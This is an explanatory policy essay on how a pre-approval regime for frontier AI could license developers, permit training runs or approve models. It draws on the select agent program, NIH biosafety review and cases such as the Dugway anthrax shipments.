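# Licensing AI developers, permitting training runs or approving models: what a pre-approval regime authorizes

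## The three things a regulator could authorize

Under a pre-approval rule, an activity is unlawful until a regulator approves it. Drug makers, banks, power stations and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens all work under such rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered extending the idea to frontier AI, meaning the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and bills now before the US Congress would do so. People usually call all such schemes "licensing", but a regulator could authorize an organization, one planned activity or one finished model. That choice strongly affects what officials get to see and how early they can refuse.

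A hypothetical company wants to build a new model. It plans a training run of several months, tests the model, lets its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments, and finally sells access to customers.

A license gives a company permission to be in the business of developing AI. Officials would look at how the company guards its models, who works there and who answers for safety, and one license could then cover many training runs and many models. A permit covers one specified piece of work, such as a training run. The company would submit its plan for the run and wait for permission, and the next run would need a new permit. A regulator could also require a permit for using a model internally. Model approval comes later, when officials can examine a trained model and its test results. If the law requires approval only before sale, the company can train a model and use it in-house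 indefinitely without permission.

### The stages of the work

A company develops a model in stages. In first-stage training, usually called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Next, staff and outside experts test the model for dangerous capabilities and try to get around its safeguards. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, before or without public release. Release gives outsiders access, either through the company's servers or through publication of the weights (the numbers that make up the model), which anybody can then copy. Updates after release may include more training, new safeguards or new tools. Real projects don't follow this order strictly.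 For example, developers save copies called checkpoints partway through a run and test those, so testing often starts long before training ends.

Many early proposals focused on pretraining because large runs need scarce chips and energy, which officials can track, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Regulators could also use scaling laws, the measured relationship between what goes into a run and how well the resulting model performs, to roughly forecast how well future models would perform.

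That forecast became less reliable after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the standard view had been that pretraining used roughly 99 percent of training computation. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share used by later stages at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow. Models like o1 also do better when they have more time to think about a user's question, which happens after training. So a permit that covers only pretraining could miss the stage at which a model acquires its most worrying skills.

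### What counts as pre-approval

Several other regulatory powers resemble pre-approval. A notification rule requires a company to tell the regulator something, but not to wait for consent. In an audit, examiners check whether a company is following the rules, and the company keeps operating in the meantime. A stop order halts something that needed no prior permission. For example, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies.

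A regulator could run a fairly demanding regime with these powers alone. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an advocacy group, relies on quarterly disclosures about automated AI research, continuous government examination, and emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would have outside evaluators review each large developer regularly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of very severe harm. In both schemes the developer can ordinarily go ahead until somebody stops it, so the work continues if the agency does nothing, whereas under pre-approval the developer would have to wait for the agency to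 act.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, falls between pre-approval and notification. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before release, and that deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. But the agency would have only 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and if the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. The bill would therefore work as pre-approval only while the agency kept up with its caseload, and with too few reviewers it would become notification with a delay of a month or two.

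Federal policy has so far been voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that, before President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. The order he signed invites developers to share models early. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes its disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore gives agencies no authority to impose such a requirement, though Congress could still grant it. ARI claims that the administration is regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. If that's accurate, developers already face something close to pre-approval in practice, but without a published test to meet.

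### Registries and licenses

"Registration" is a particularly confusing word because it can mean either a license or a mere record. For select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a US list whose possession requires federal registration, it is in substance a license. Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, a person or organization "shall not possess, use, or transfer" a select agent without a certificate, so a laboratory breaks the law just by storing one without a certificate. According to Anderljung and colleagues, registration also brings handling rules, security risk assessments of the people involved, and inspections.

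Most proposals for AI model registries are much less demanding. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) cites the select agent program as a precedent but recommends that an AI registry impose no licensing requirements or mandatory standards. Developers would have to register a qualifying model before deployment and report details such as its size, its training data and the results of any evaluations, or face fines. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the duty as "just disclosure". Hadfield argues that governments need a registry because they cannot yet tell which risks are real and have to see the models before they can write sensible rules.

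These schemes resemble pre-approval because they, too, would make deployment without registration unlawful. But in a pure registry, unlike under the select agent rule, no official may turn down a complete and honest application. A developer could disclose alarming test results, receive its registration and release the model the same week.

Hadfield's version of a registry is closer to a license because it includes what she calls an "off-switch". Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration is valid, perhaps at every call to the model, so the government could quickly halt the model's deployment by suspending its registration. The regulator still couldn't refuse a registration at the start, but it could withdraw one later, as a licensing authority can withdraw a license. The off-switch relies on buyers, and a developer that uses its own model in-house has none. Hadfield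 leaves open whether anyone should check registration for purely internal deployment.

### The object and the trigger

Every such rule also needs a trigger, which is the test for whom or what it covers. The trigger can differ from the object of authorization, the thing the permission is for. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory language for a trigger based on the firm. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If a legislature adopted that language and required every covered developer to get approval for each model before release, the trigger would be the firm's spending and the object would be the model. A covered firm would then need approval even for a modest model, while a rival below the spending threshold could release a more dangerous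 one without approval.

A single training run above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation) could also bring a company under the law, which could then require a license covering its security, its hiring and everything else it does with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such hybrids, which have a model-based trigger but rules for the whole organization.

A law can single out certain companies without requiring them to get permission first. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for "entity-based regulation", in which the law picks out companies and attends to what they do. They take no position on how strict the requirements should be, and prior permission is only one possibility. ARI's blueprint doesn't require prior permission. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the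 past year. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, also picks out particular developers, namely those of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending.

### A grid of possible permissions

Anderljung and colleagues use "license" for any of these permissions and divide licenses by stage. One kind would allow a company to develop a frontier model, and another would allow it to deploy the model widely. They add in a footnote that in both cases "one could license either the activity or the entity", which gives four combinations. Adding the artifact would make six. Its omission is odd, because the paper compares deployment licensing to the drug industry, where a product must be properly tested before anyone can sell it.

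| | Organization | Activity | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Registration of a laboratory before it may possess a select agent | Federal permission for an AI training run | Experimental certificate for an aircraft still under test |
| **Deployment** | A bank's license to operate | Permission to offer a risky model for specified safe uses only | Approval of a drug for sale |

Most of the examples come from established regulation. The training permission comes from a proposed law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would require companies to get federal permission before training AI models, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. The permission for specified uses is hypothetical. It adapts a suggestion by Anderljung and colleagues that a developer whose model has both severe risks and safe applications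 might deploy it only for the beneficial ones. A regulator could make that restriction a condition of deployment.

In the development row, frontier AI fits least well under "artifact". An inspector can examine an experimental aircraft before its test flight, but a model in training keeps changing, so the nearest thing to inspect is a checkpoint. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that it may make sense to require assessments partway through training, in case dangerous capabilities have already emerged. Such an assessment would become a permission if the developer needed an official's consent to resume training.

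A single law can also require more than one kind of authorization. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, companies would need authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and the models would need approval before deployment. The bill is still in committee.

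### Why permission at deployment may come too late

Anderljung and colleagues doubt that a deployment license is enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because somebody may steal or leak the model before the regulator decides, and refusing the license would then accomplish little. They cite LLaMa, which Meta announced in February 2023, offering the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on multiple websites. That leak followed a limited release, so it is better evidence about the risk of giving weights to outsiders than about theft from inside a company.

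They also worry about use before release. Developers often try a model at small scale, give it to paid testers and use it internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also keep a model to itself and sell the intellectual property it helps develop, in which case the regulator would never receive a release application. A development license could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. It would also let the regulator see what is being built while there is still time to adjust the rules.

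ARI's blueprint counts internal use as "deployment" because, it argues, there is evidence that internally deployed models can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public gets any of them. A pre-approval law could borrow that definition. The hypothetical company would then need permission before its engineers started working with the model, but it would not need a permit for the training run, so the law would still not cover theft during training.

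Anderljung and colleagues support licensing only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that requiring licenses for the systems of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warn that regulation can strengthen incumbents. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the warning is worth taking seriously.

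Whether today's models meet that standard is in dispute. Baker Botts points out that the incidents leading labs have recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. But the standard concerns potential harm, and the purpose of requiring prior permission is to prevent that harm before it occurs. It is harder to judge whether other approaches are inadequate. ARI and Anthropic think examinations and a power to halt will be enough, while Sanders and Casar want developers to get permission first.

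## Licensing the organization

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003 and handles select agent registration. Officials vet the institution, its staff and its buildings before any dangerous work starts. A license for AI developers would involve roughly the same process.

*Select Agents and Toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists several dozen pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus, ricin and the plague bacterium. A laboratory can usually tell whether it needs a certificate by checking its materials against the list. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI models, so proposals to license developers have to rely on rough substitutes such as spending or training computation.

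### How a laboratory gets a certificate

A private university that wants to study the plague bacterium applies to the CDC, listing the agents it wants to keep, the rooms it will use, the people who will have access and the work they will do. It also names a Responsible Official, who must have the authority to act for the university and be physically present on site. This person answers to the government for compliance and makes sure that every registered room is inspected each year. Federal inspectors then visit. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the university gets its certificate only once it has met every requirement.

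A unit of the FBI also runs a records check on the university, the Responsible Official, the managers in charge of the agents and everyone who will have access to them. If the applicant were a company, the FBI would also check anyone who owned at least half of it. Access includes the ability to gain possession of an agent, so a researcher with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. Unapproved cleaners need a constant escort wherever they could reach an agent. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from the check on the institution, but their staff are still checked.

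At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held approval. During the year the FBI identified 18 people as ineligible, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of criminal convictions. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost. A researcher with bad intentions but a clean record would pass the records check. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability itself and keep doing so, partly through reports from colleagues.

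The university must write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, then review and rehearse them every year. More dangerous agents have stricter requirements. Plague is a Tier 1 agent, so the university needs at least three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm, and guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers would delay an intruder until they arrive. A laboratory with smallpox virus needs four barriers, and staff who work with it unescorted need Top Secret clearances. A license for AI developers could similarly require a company to guard the weights of its more capable models more closely than those of its less capable ones.

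Approval can be slow. In 2024 the program handled 15 applications from new institutions, two of which dated from 2019. It approved seven that year, including one from 2019. Some applicants may have caused their own delays, for instance by taking years to finish a laboratory. Even so, if an AI company had to wait that long, its competitors would release several generations of models in the meantime.

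### What the certificate covers

A certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings. It specifies which agents the institution may keep and which activities it may carry out. The institution must apply for an amendment and have it approved before it changes any of these or replaces its Responsible Official. A few especially risky kinds of experiment need separate permission.

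So officials are approving lines of work as well as institutions. In 2024 they approved 960 amendments that had needed review, or about four for each of the 230 registered institutions. Of those amendments, 677 added or modified a work objective. A similar AI license would name a company's data centers and research programs, and the company would need approval to start anything outside them. The regulator's control would depend on how the certificate described the work. A certificate for "training language models" would cover almost anything a developer does, while one that listed each planned run would work like a separate permit for each run.

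The rules also apply to anyone who possesses an agent, whoever first grew it. A laboratory may generally send an agent only to an institution with a certificate for that agent, and officials must authorize the transfer in advance. They authorized 231 transfers in 2024. If only AI developers needed a license, the rules would not cover others who hold a model's weights, such as a cloud company or a business customer. If the law treated weights the way it treats plague bacteria, each of them would need a license. A developer could not lawfully publish its weights online, because most of the people downloading them would not have a license.

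### Inspections and penalties

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* (2005) allows officials to visit any regulated site without notice and copy its records. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. Inspectors tell the laboratory immediately when they find a problem that compromises safety or security.

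A laboratory with serious or repeated violations has 30 days to fix them, or it can agree to a longer corrective action plan and send progress reports. Officials can also suspend part of a registration. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a partial suspension may apply to certain agents, one lead scientist's work or one area of the site, and the rest of the institution can keep working.

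After a full suspension or revocation, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow official instructions about what to do with them. Officials can impose either one even without a violation if they determine that public health and safety require it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* gives the laboratory 30 days to appeal in writing, and a revocation stays in force in the meantime.

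In 2024 officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations. Two institutions were on corrective action plans, and officials referred one institution to investigators over its inventory and records. The program takes such low numbers as evidence that most laboratories comply, but they could also mean that officials are reluctant to shut a laboratory down. One year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

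Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, a category that includes needlesticks, spills and other possible exposures. None made anyone ill. Registered institutions reported 83 of the releases and unregistered ones reported 190. Of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, 876 were at unregistered institutions. Many of those institutions are presumably clinical laboratories, where staff may open a patient's sample before they know what is in it.

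The comparison is a little unfair to the clinical laboratories, since staff at a registered laboratory know they are handling plague. But it shows that licensing covers institutions that set out to do dangerous work and misses those that come across the danger by accident. Licensing would similarly miss an AI developer that fell below the threshold but whose model turned out to be far more capable than anybody expected.

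Laboratories also reported nine losses and no thefts. The Federal Select Agent Program attributes eight of the losses to record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth.

### The live anthrax from Dugway

The program's worst known failure involved a registered Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Staff there irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then shipped them to other laboratories for uses such as testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that spores from Dugway still grew. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) that Dugway had mistakenly sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories worldwide over 12 years.

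Nobody noticed sooner partly because officials weren't collecting the relevant information. GAO found that the program's incident forms didn't require a laboratory to identify cases in which it had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The program initially counted 10 such incidents from 2003 through 2015, and GAO found 11 more. Laboratories also had little federal guidance on how to kill pathogens reliably.

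The definition of a select agent added to the problem because it excludes dead agents. Once Dugway's staff believed the spores were dead, they could send them to laboratories that had no certificate without asking anyone. An inspector could confirm that Dugway's live stocks were locked up without learning that the supposedly dead spores were alive.

The government tightened the rules in January 2017. A laboratory that kills an agent and wants to treat it as exempt must now generally use a procedure it has validated with data, and must test for survivors. The Responsible Official must investigate failures and review the procedures every year.

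An AI license could have the same gap if it let developers decide which of their models were too weak to be covered. A company might try to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, classify the result as harmless and release it outside the license conditions. If the removal had failed, inspecting the company's security and staff wouldn't reveal it, so somebody would have to test the model.

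### Early proposals to license AI developers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea of an AI license to wide attention when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away.

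An "effort" could be a company, a research program or a single training run. In his opening statement, Altman had referred to licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities", which sounds more like permission for each model. The power to revoke a license fits a company most naturally, though a regulator can also withdraw a product's approval. He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. A legislator could fairly read his proposals as a company license with a separate approval for each model, or as model approval alone.

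In September 2023 the leaders of that subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation that comes closer to licensing organizations. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit "companies seeking licenses". To keep a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

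The senators' framework doesn't say whether each model would need a license. Licensing would include the "registration of information about A.I. models", so officials would learn about individual models. But if a licensed company then built a far more capable model, it might need a new license or might only have to submit some details. Officials could refuse the new model if it needed its own license, but otherwise they could only act against the company's license.

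### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for aiming AI regulation at companies, though they do not endorse licensing. They describe requirements ranging from disclosure to the site licenses and constant inspections used for nuclear power, but recommend only some kind of transparency requirement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare bank regulation with drug regulation. US law regulates many financial institutions as institutions, because they offer services continuously and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation applies to individual products. Once a drug has shipped, the company usually can't do anything to make it riskier, and the process of developing drugs changes little from year to year. They think AI has more in common with banking. People constantly find new ways to attack a widely used model,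 so its safety depends on whether the company keeps monitoring it.

This argument is persuasive for a model that a company runs on its own servers. It is weaker when the company has published the model's weights, because it has little control over the model afterward, as with a drug that has shipped. Regulators can also combine the two approaches. Even the Food and Drug Administration once ran a pilot program to certify makers of medical software in advance.

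A stronger argument for licensing the organization is that some risks come from how a developer is run rather than from any model. A developer might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such problems. An examiner who looked only at the company's models would miss all of these.

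Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that lacks sensitive knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but someone who used them together could do serious harm. A regulator that oversees the company could ask how the company keeps the two apart.

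Regulating companies also makes it less important to define a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that required a disclosure for every new model would have to specify which changes produce one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on the capabilities and dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

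That avoids arguments about where one model ends and another begins. But the company would still have to judge first whether a gain is large or a risk substantial. This vagueness may be tolerable for disclosure, since a company that is unsure can report anyway. If a license required consent for major decisions, an unsure company would have to stop work or risk breaking the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger is meant to be easy to apply. They expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often. They also note that a spending trigger avoids many of the disputes over how to count training computation. The figure is an example, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing.

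Dangerous capabilities are what people worry about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that using them as the trigger for regulation would give developers a reason not to look for them. A company that never tested whether its model could deceive people would have no result to disclose and might escape regulation altogether. A trigger based on spending doesn't create the same incentive, because a company can't avoid finding out what it spends.

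A company could, however, try to split its spending among several subsidiaries so that none of them reached $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labor law by treating related companies as one. Such an attempt would also be easy to spot, since Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

### State duties without a license

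California and New York already regulate large AI developers without requiring a license. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

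Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and publish information about a new frontier model when they deploy it. Companies that meet the computation threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties. The state can seek fines from a company that breaks the rules, but no official has to approve a model before its release.

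New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers based on how much they had spent on training computation. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Both states therefore use the kind of hybrid trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a possible intermediate step. A company that spent billions on research without starting a training run of 10^26 operations would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, but neither state's law would cover it.

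### Dangerous projects at licensed companies

When a company applies for a license, officials can check whether it has good security, trustworthy staff and someone in charge of safety, but not whether next year's project is a bad idea. If the license covers AI development in general, the company may lawfully start a training run that the same officials would have refused if they had seen the plan.

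A regulator can attach conditions to an organization's license. The select agent rules tie a certificate to specific activities, so a laboratory permitted to develop a diagnostic test for plague needs approval before it does other work with the bacterium. An AI license could likewise require the company to get consent before it begins a new kind of training or gives a model control over its own safety systems.

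Each such condition makes the license more like a set of permits. Four amendments a year per laboratory is manageable for both sides. AI developers change their methods far more often, and a regulator that had to approve every change would soon have a backlog. If only major changes needed consent, the law would again have to define "major". Conditions that hold for months at a time, such as security standards, staff vetting and a duty to report incidents, suit a license best.

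### Whether anyone would revoke the license

Revocation might be too drastic to use. A university that loses its registration has to stop some research but can carry on with everything else. If a leading AI company lost a license that covered running models as well as developing them, its customers could lose the service the same day. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies might come to use a single AI system. The company would know that a regulator would hesitate to shut down such a system over poor record-keeping.

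GAO's findings suggest that officials can be inconsistent even with much milder measures. GAO found that the select agent program referred some laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill pathogens completely, but did not refer two such incidents in 2014 at laboratories of the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. An AI regulator might find it similarly awkward to punish a company that the government relied on.

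Graduated penalties would help because a company could believe that the regulator would impose them. A regulator could suspend permission to start new training runs while letting existing services continue, much as the select agent program can suspend one scientist's work and leave the rest of the laboratory open. The regulator could also restrict a single data center or require a corrective action plan with deadlines.

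Partial suspension works only when the problem has clear boundaries. The select agent program reserves it for failures that are limited and not systemic. If thieves could reach the weights of every model a company owns, suspending new training would leave those weights just as exposed. The regulator would have to order better security and perhaps put its own people on site until the company had fixed the problem. Even full revocation might not help much, because the weights would still exist. The select agent rules require a laboratory that loses its registration to secure its agents and follow instructions on their disposal, and an AI license would need a similar requirement.

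### Protection for incumbents

Licenses can also protect the companies that already hold them. A new company has to pay for security and compliance staff before it earns anything, while an established one can spread the cost over a large business. Altman's testimony attracted suspicion because OpenAI was already a leader in the field when he asked for a licensing agency. He did tell the senators that new rules shouldn't stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers.

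The select agent program offers only weak evidence either way. The number of registered institutions has generally fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew over the decade to 2024. Burdensome rules might explain some of these withdrawals, but the three institutions that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Also, most registered institutions are universities and government bodies, so their experience may be a poor guide to competition between companies.

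The usual answer is a high threshold, which solves much of the problem. If the threshold were $1 billion in annual spending, no ordinary startup would need a license, and a company able to spend that much could probably afford the compliance staff. But a challenger that grew past the threshold would need a license just as it was trying to catch up with the leaders, and a delay of even a year could ruin it. A legislature could reduce the damage by granting provisional licenses or letting companies apply well before they reached the threshold.

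A higher threshold, though, leaves out more developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might one day spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They suggest that a separate set of rules could cover the companies building such models if there were few enough to manage. Otherwise, governments might consider strict controls on who may possess or use a powerful model, as they already control who may possess plague. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such controls would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident about investing heavily in the defense of critical infrastructure, but they admit they have no very good answer for regulating the developers that a high threshold would miss.

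## Permitting the training run

Under a permit system, even a licensed company would need approval for each training run. For nearly 50 years, biologists have similarly had to describe certain genetic engineering experiments to a committee and get its approval before starting them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, wrote the rules, called the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. These molecules are roughly DNA or RNA that people have spliced together or made from scratch. NIH (2026) makes compliance a condition of its grants, and the rules apply to any institution with NIH support that does this kind of research. A company that takes no NIH money generally doesn't have to follow them.

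### How a committee reviews an experiment

Each of these institutions must register an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) with NIH. The committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection to the institution. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of an experiment, first decides which of six categories the experiment falls into.

| Type of experiment | Who must approve it | When work may start |
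|---|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if that could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the IBC | After both approve, with at least 15 days for public comment |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's science policy office and the IBC | After both approve |
| Putting engineered genetic material into human volunteers | The IBC, plus any other authority with jurisdiction | After all approve |
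| Many experiments with disease-causing microbes | The IBC | After it approves |
| Various lower-risk experiments | Nobody, but the investigator must notify the IBC | At the same time as the notification |
| Exempt experiments | Nobody | Immediately |

Suppose a virologist wants to insert a gene from one virus into another, and the work falls into the fourth category. Under the NIH Guidelines, she files a signed document that identifies the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the organism that will receive them and the vector that will carry them. If she wants the gene to produce a protein, she has to name the protein. She also proposes containment conditions and, according to an NIH brochure for investigators, suitable laboratory practices.

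NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups and defines four biosafety levels for laboratories, with level 4 the strictest. The risk assessment starts from the risk group of the original organism and then considers what the scientist plans to do with the organism. Researchers can grow dengue virus at level 2, for example, but NIH recommends a higher level when they infect animals with it. If an organism combines genes from several sources, the initial assumption should be that each gene will work as it did in its original host. Investigators and committees must also consider that the combination could be riskier than any of the parts.

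The IBC has to approve the risk assessment and the containment level, and it also considers the laboratory's facilities and the staff's training. It could therefore refuse to let the virologist start until she moved to a better-equipped laboratory or trained her team. If she later wanted to modify the experiment, she would need approval first. The committee itself currently needs NIH's approval to lower the containment level for any project.

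The institution must report significant problems, violations and accidents to NIH within 30 days. It must report some exposures immediately, including any potential exposure in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory.

NIH wants to replace these rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments until October 19 on a draft that covers natural pathogens as well as engineered ones and removes "red tape for low-risk research". An IBC can't currently delegate its decisions, but under the draft one member or a small group could approve certain classes of experiment, such as work with well-characterized cell lines. NIH would still decide the first request to lower containment for microbes in the two most dangerous risk groups, but IBCs could decide requests for the next group down. Institutions would also have to post their incident reports online.

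A regulator of AI training would need a way to sort applications. Developers run many small experiments, and if the same officials had to review each one, they would have little time for the largest runs.

### Experiments that need federal approval

A laboratory registered to work with a select agent pathogen still needs separate federal approval for a few kinds of experiment. eCFR's *Restricted experiments* (2005) lists three. Without approval, a laboratory may not make a select agent resistant to a drug in a way that could compromise control of a disease. It may not create DNA with genes for the most potent select toxins, those that kill half the test animals at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. It also may not combine SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, with genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous, or the reverse. The Department of Agriculture has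 parallel rules, which in some cases also cover chemical resistance, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance*.

To get approval, the laboratory sends a written request with supporting scientific information. Officials answer in writing and can attach conditions. If the laboratory breaks the select agent rules, officials can revoke the approval or suspend the laboratory's whole registration.

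Two of the three kinds closely match the top two rows of the NIH table, so a laboratory with NIH funding may need approval from its own committee, from NIH and from the select agent program. Unlike NIH's requirements, the restricted-experiment rule is law, so privately funded laboratories must obey it too.

The rule also bars laboratories from possessing the products of an unapproved experiment. Without that provision, a scientist who had made a virus without approval might keep it and argue that the experiment was over. An AI law could likewise bar a company from keeping or using the weights from a training run that lacked a required permit. Otherwise the company might pay a fine and keep the model.

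A short list is easy to apply, but somebody has to think of each danger in advance. Officials added the SARS combinations only in November 2021, well into the pandemic.

### The Boston University virus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported that they had given an early strain of SARS-CoV-2 the spike protein from Omicron, the much milder variant then dominant. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron was milder. The chimeric virus killed 80 percent of the infected mice, which were of a type especially vulnerable to SARS-CoV-2. Omicron killed none, and the early strain killed all of them.

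Scientists added Omicron's spike to the early strain of COVID. Newspapers reported that they had created a deadlier COVID, and the university replied that the chimera was less deadly than the early strain. Both statements were true, because the chimera was deadlier than Omicron but somewhat less deadly than the early strain.

The university's IBC and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work. But an official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that had funded some of the team's research, said the institute hadn't known about this experiment and would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. Federal policy at the time called for a higher level of review if funded research was reasonably anticipated to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The university said it had no duty to ask NIH, because it had paid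 for the experiment itself and had used NIH money only for tools and techniques.

The restricted-experiment rule didn't settle the matter either. It covers mixtures of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus, and both parts of this chimera came from SARS-CoV-2.

The dispute should be judged without the results in mice, because a reviewer would have had to decide before anyone had them. The researchers had reason to expect a virus somewhere between its two parents in deadliness, and a cautious reviewer could reasonably have asked for more scrutiny of anything potentially deadlier than the circulating strain. An AI permit would raise the same problem if it depended on whether a run was likely to produce a "more dangerous" model, so the law would have to specify which model to compare the new one with. Otherwise, the company could compare its plan with its own best model, which might be more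 capable than anything the public had, and conclude that the new run added little.

### Current rules on pathogen research

In May 2025, an executive order from President Trump suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", which broadly means making a pathogen more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for such research outright. It replaces a 2024 policy that relied more on lists.

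The ban covers seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resist treatment and reviving an extinct one. It applies only if the research could also cause serious harm to society, for example through an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. A project can fall under the ban if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, so researchers don't have to intend it. The definition still doesn't specify which parent strain to compare a chimera with.

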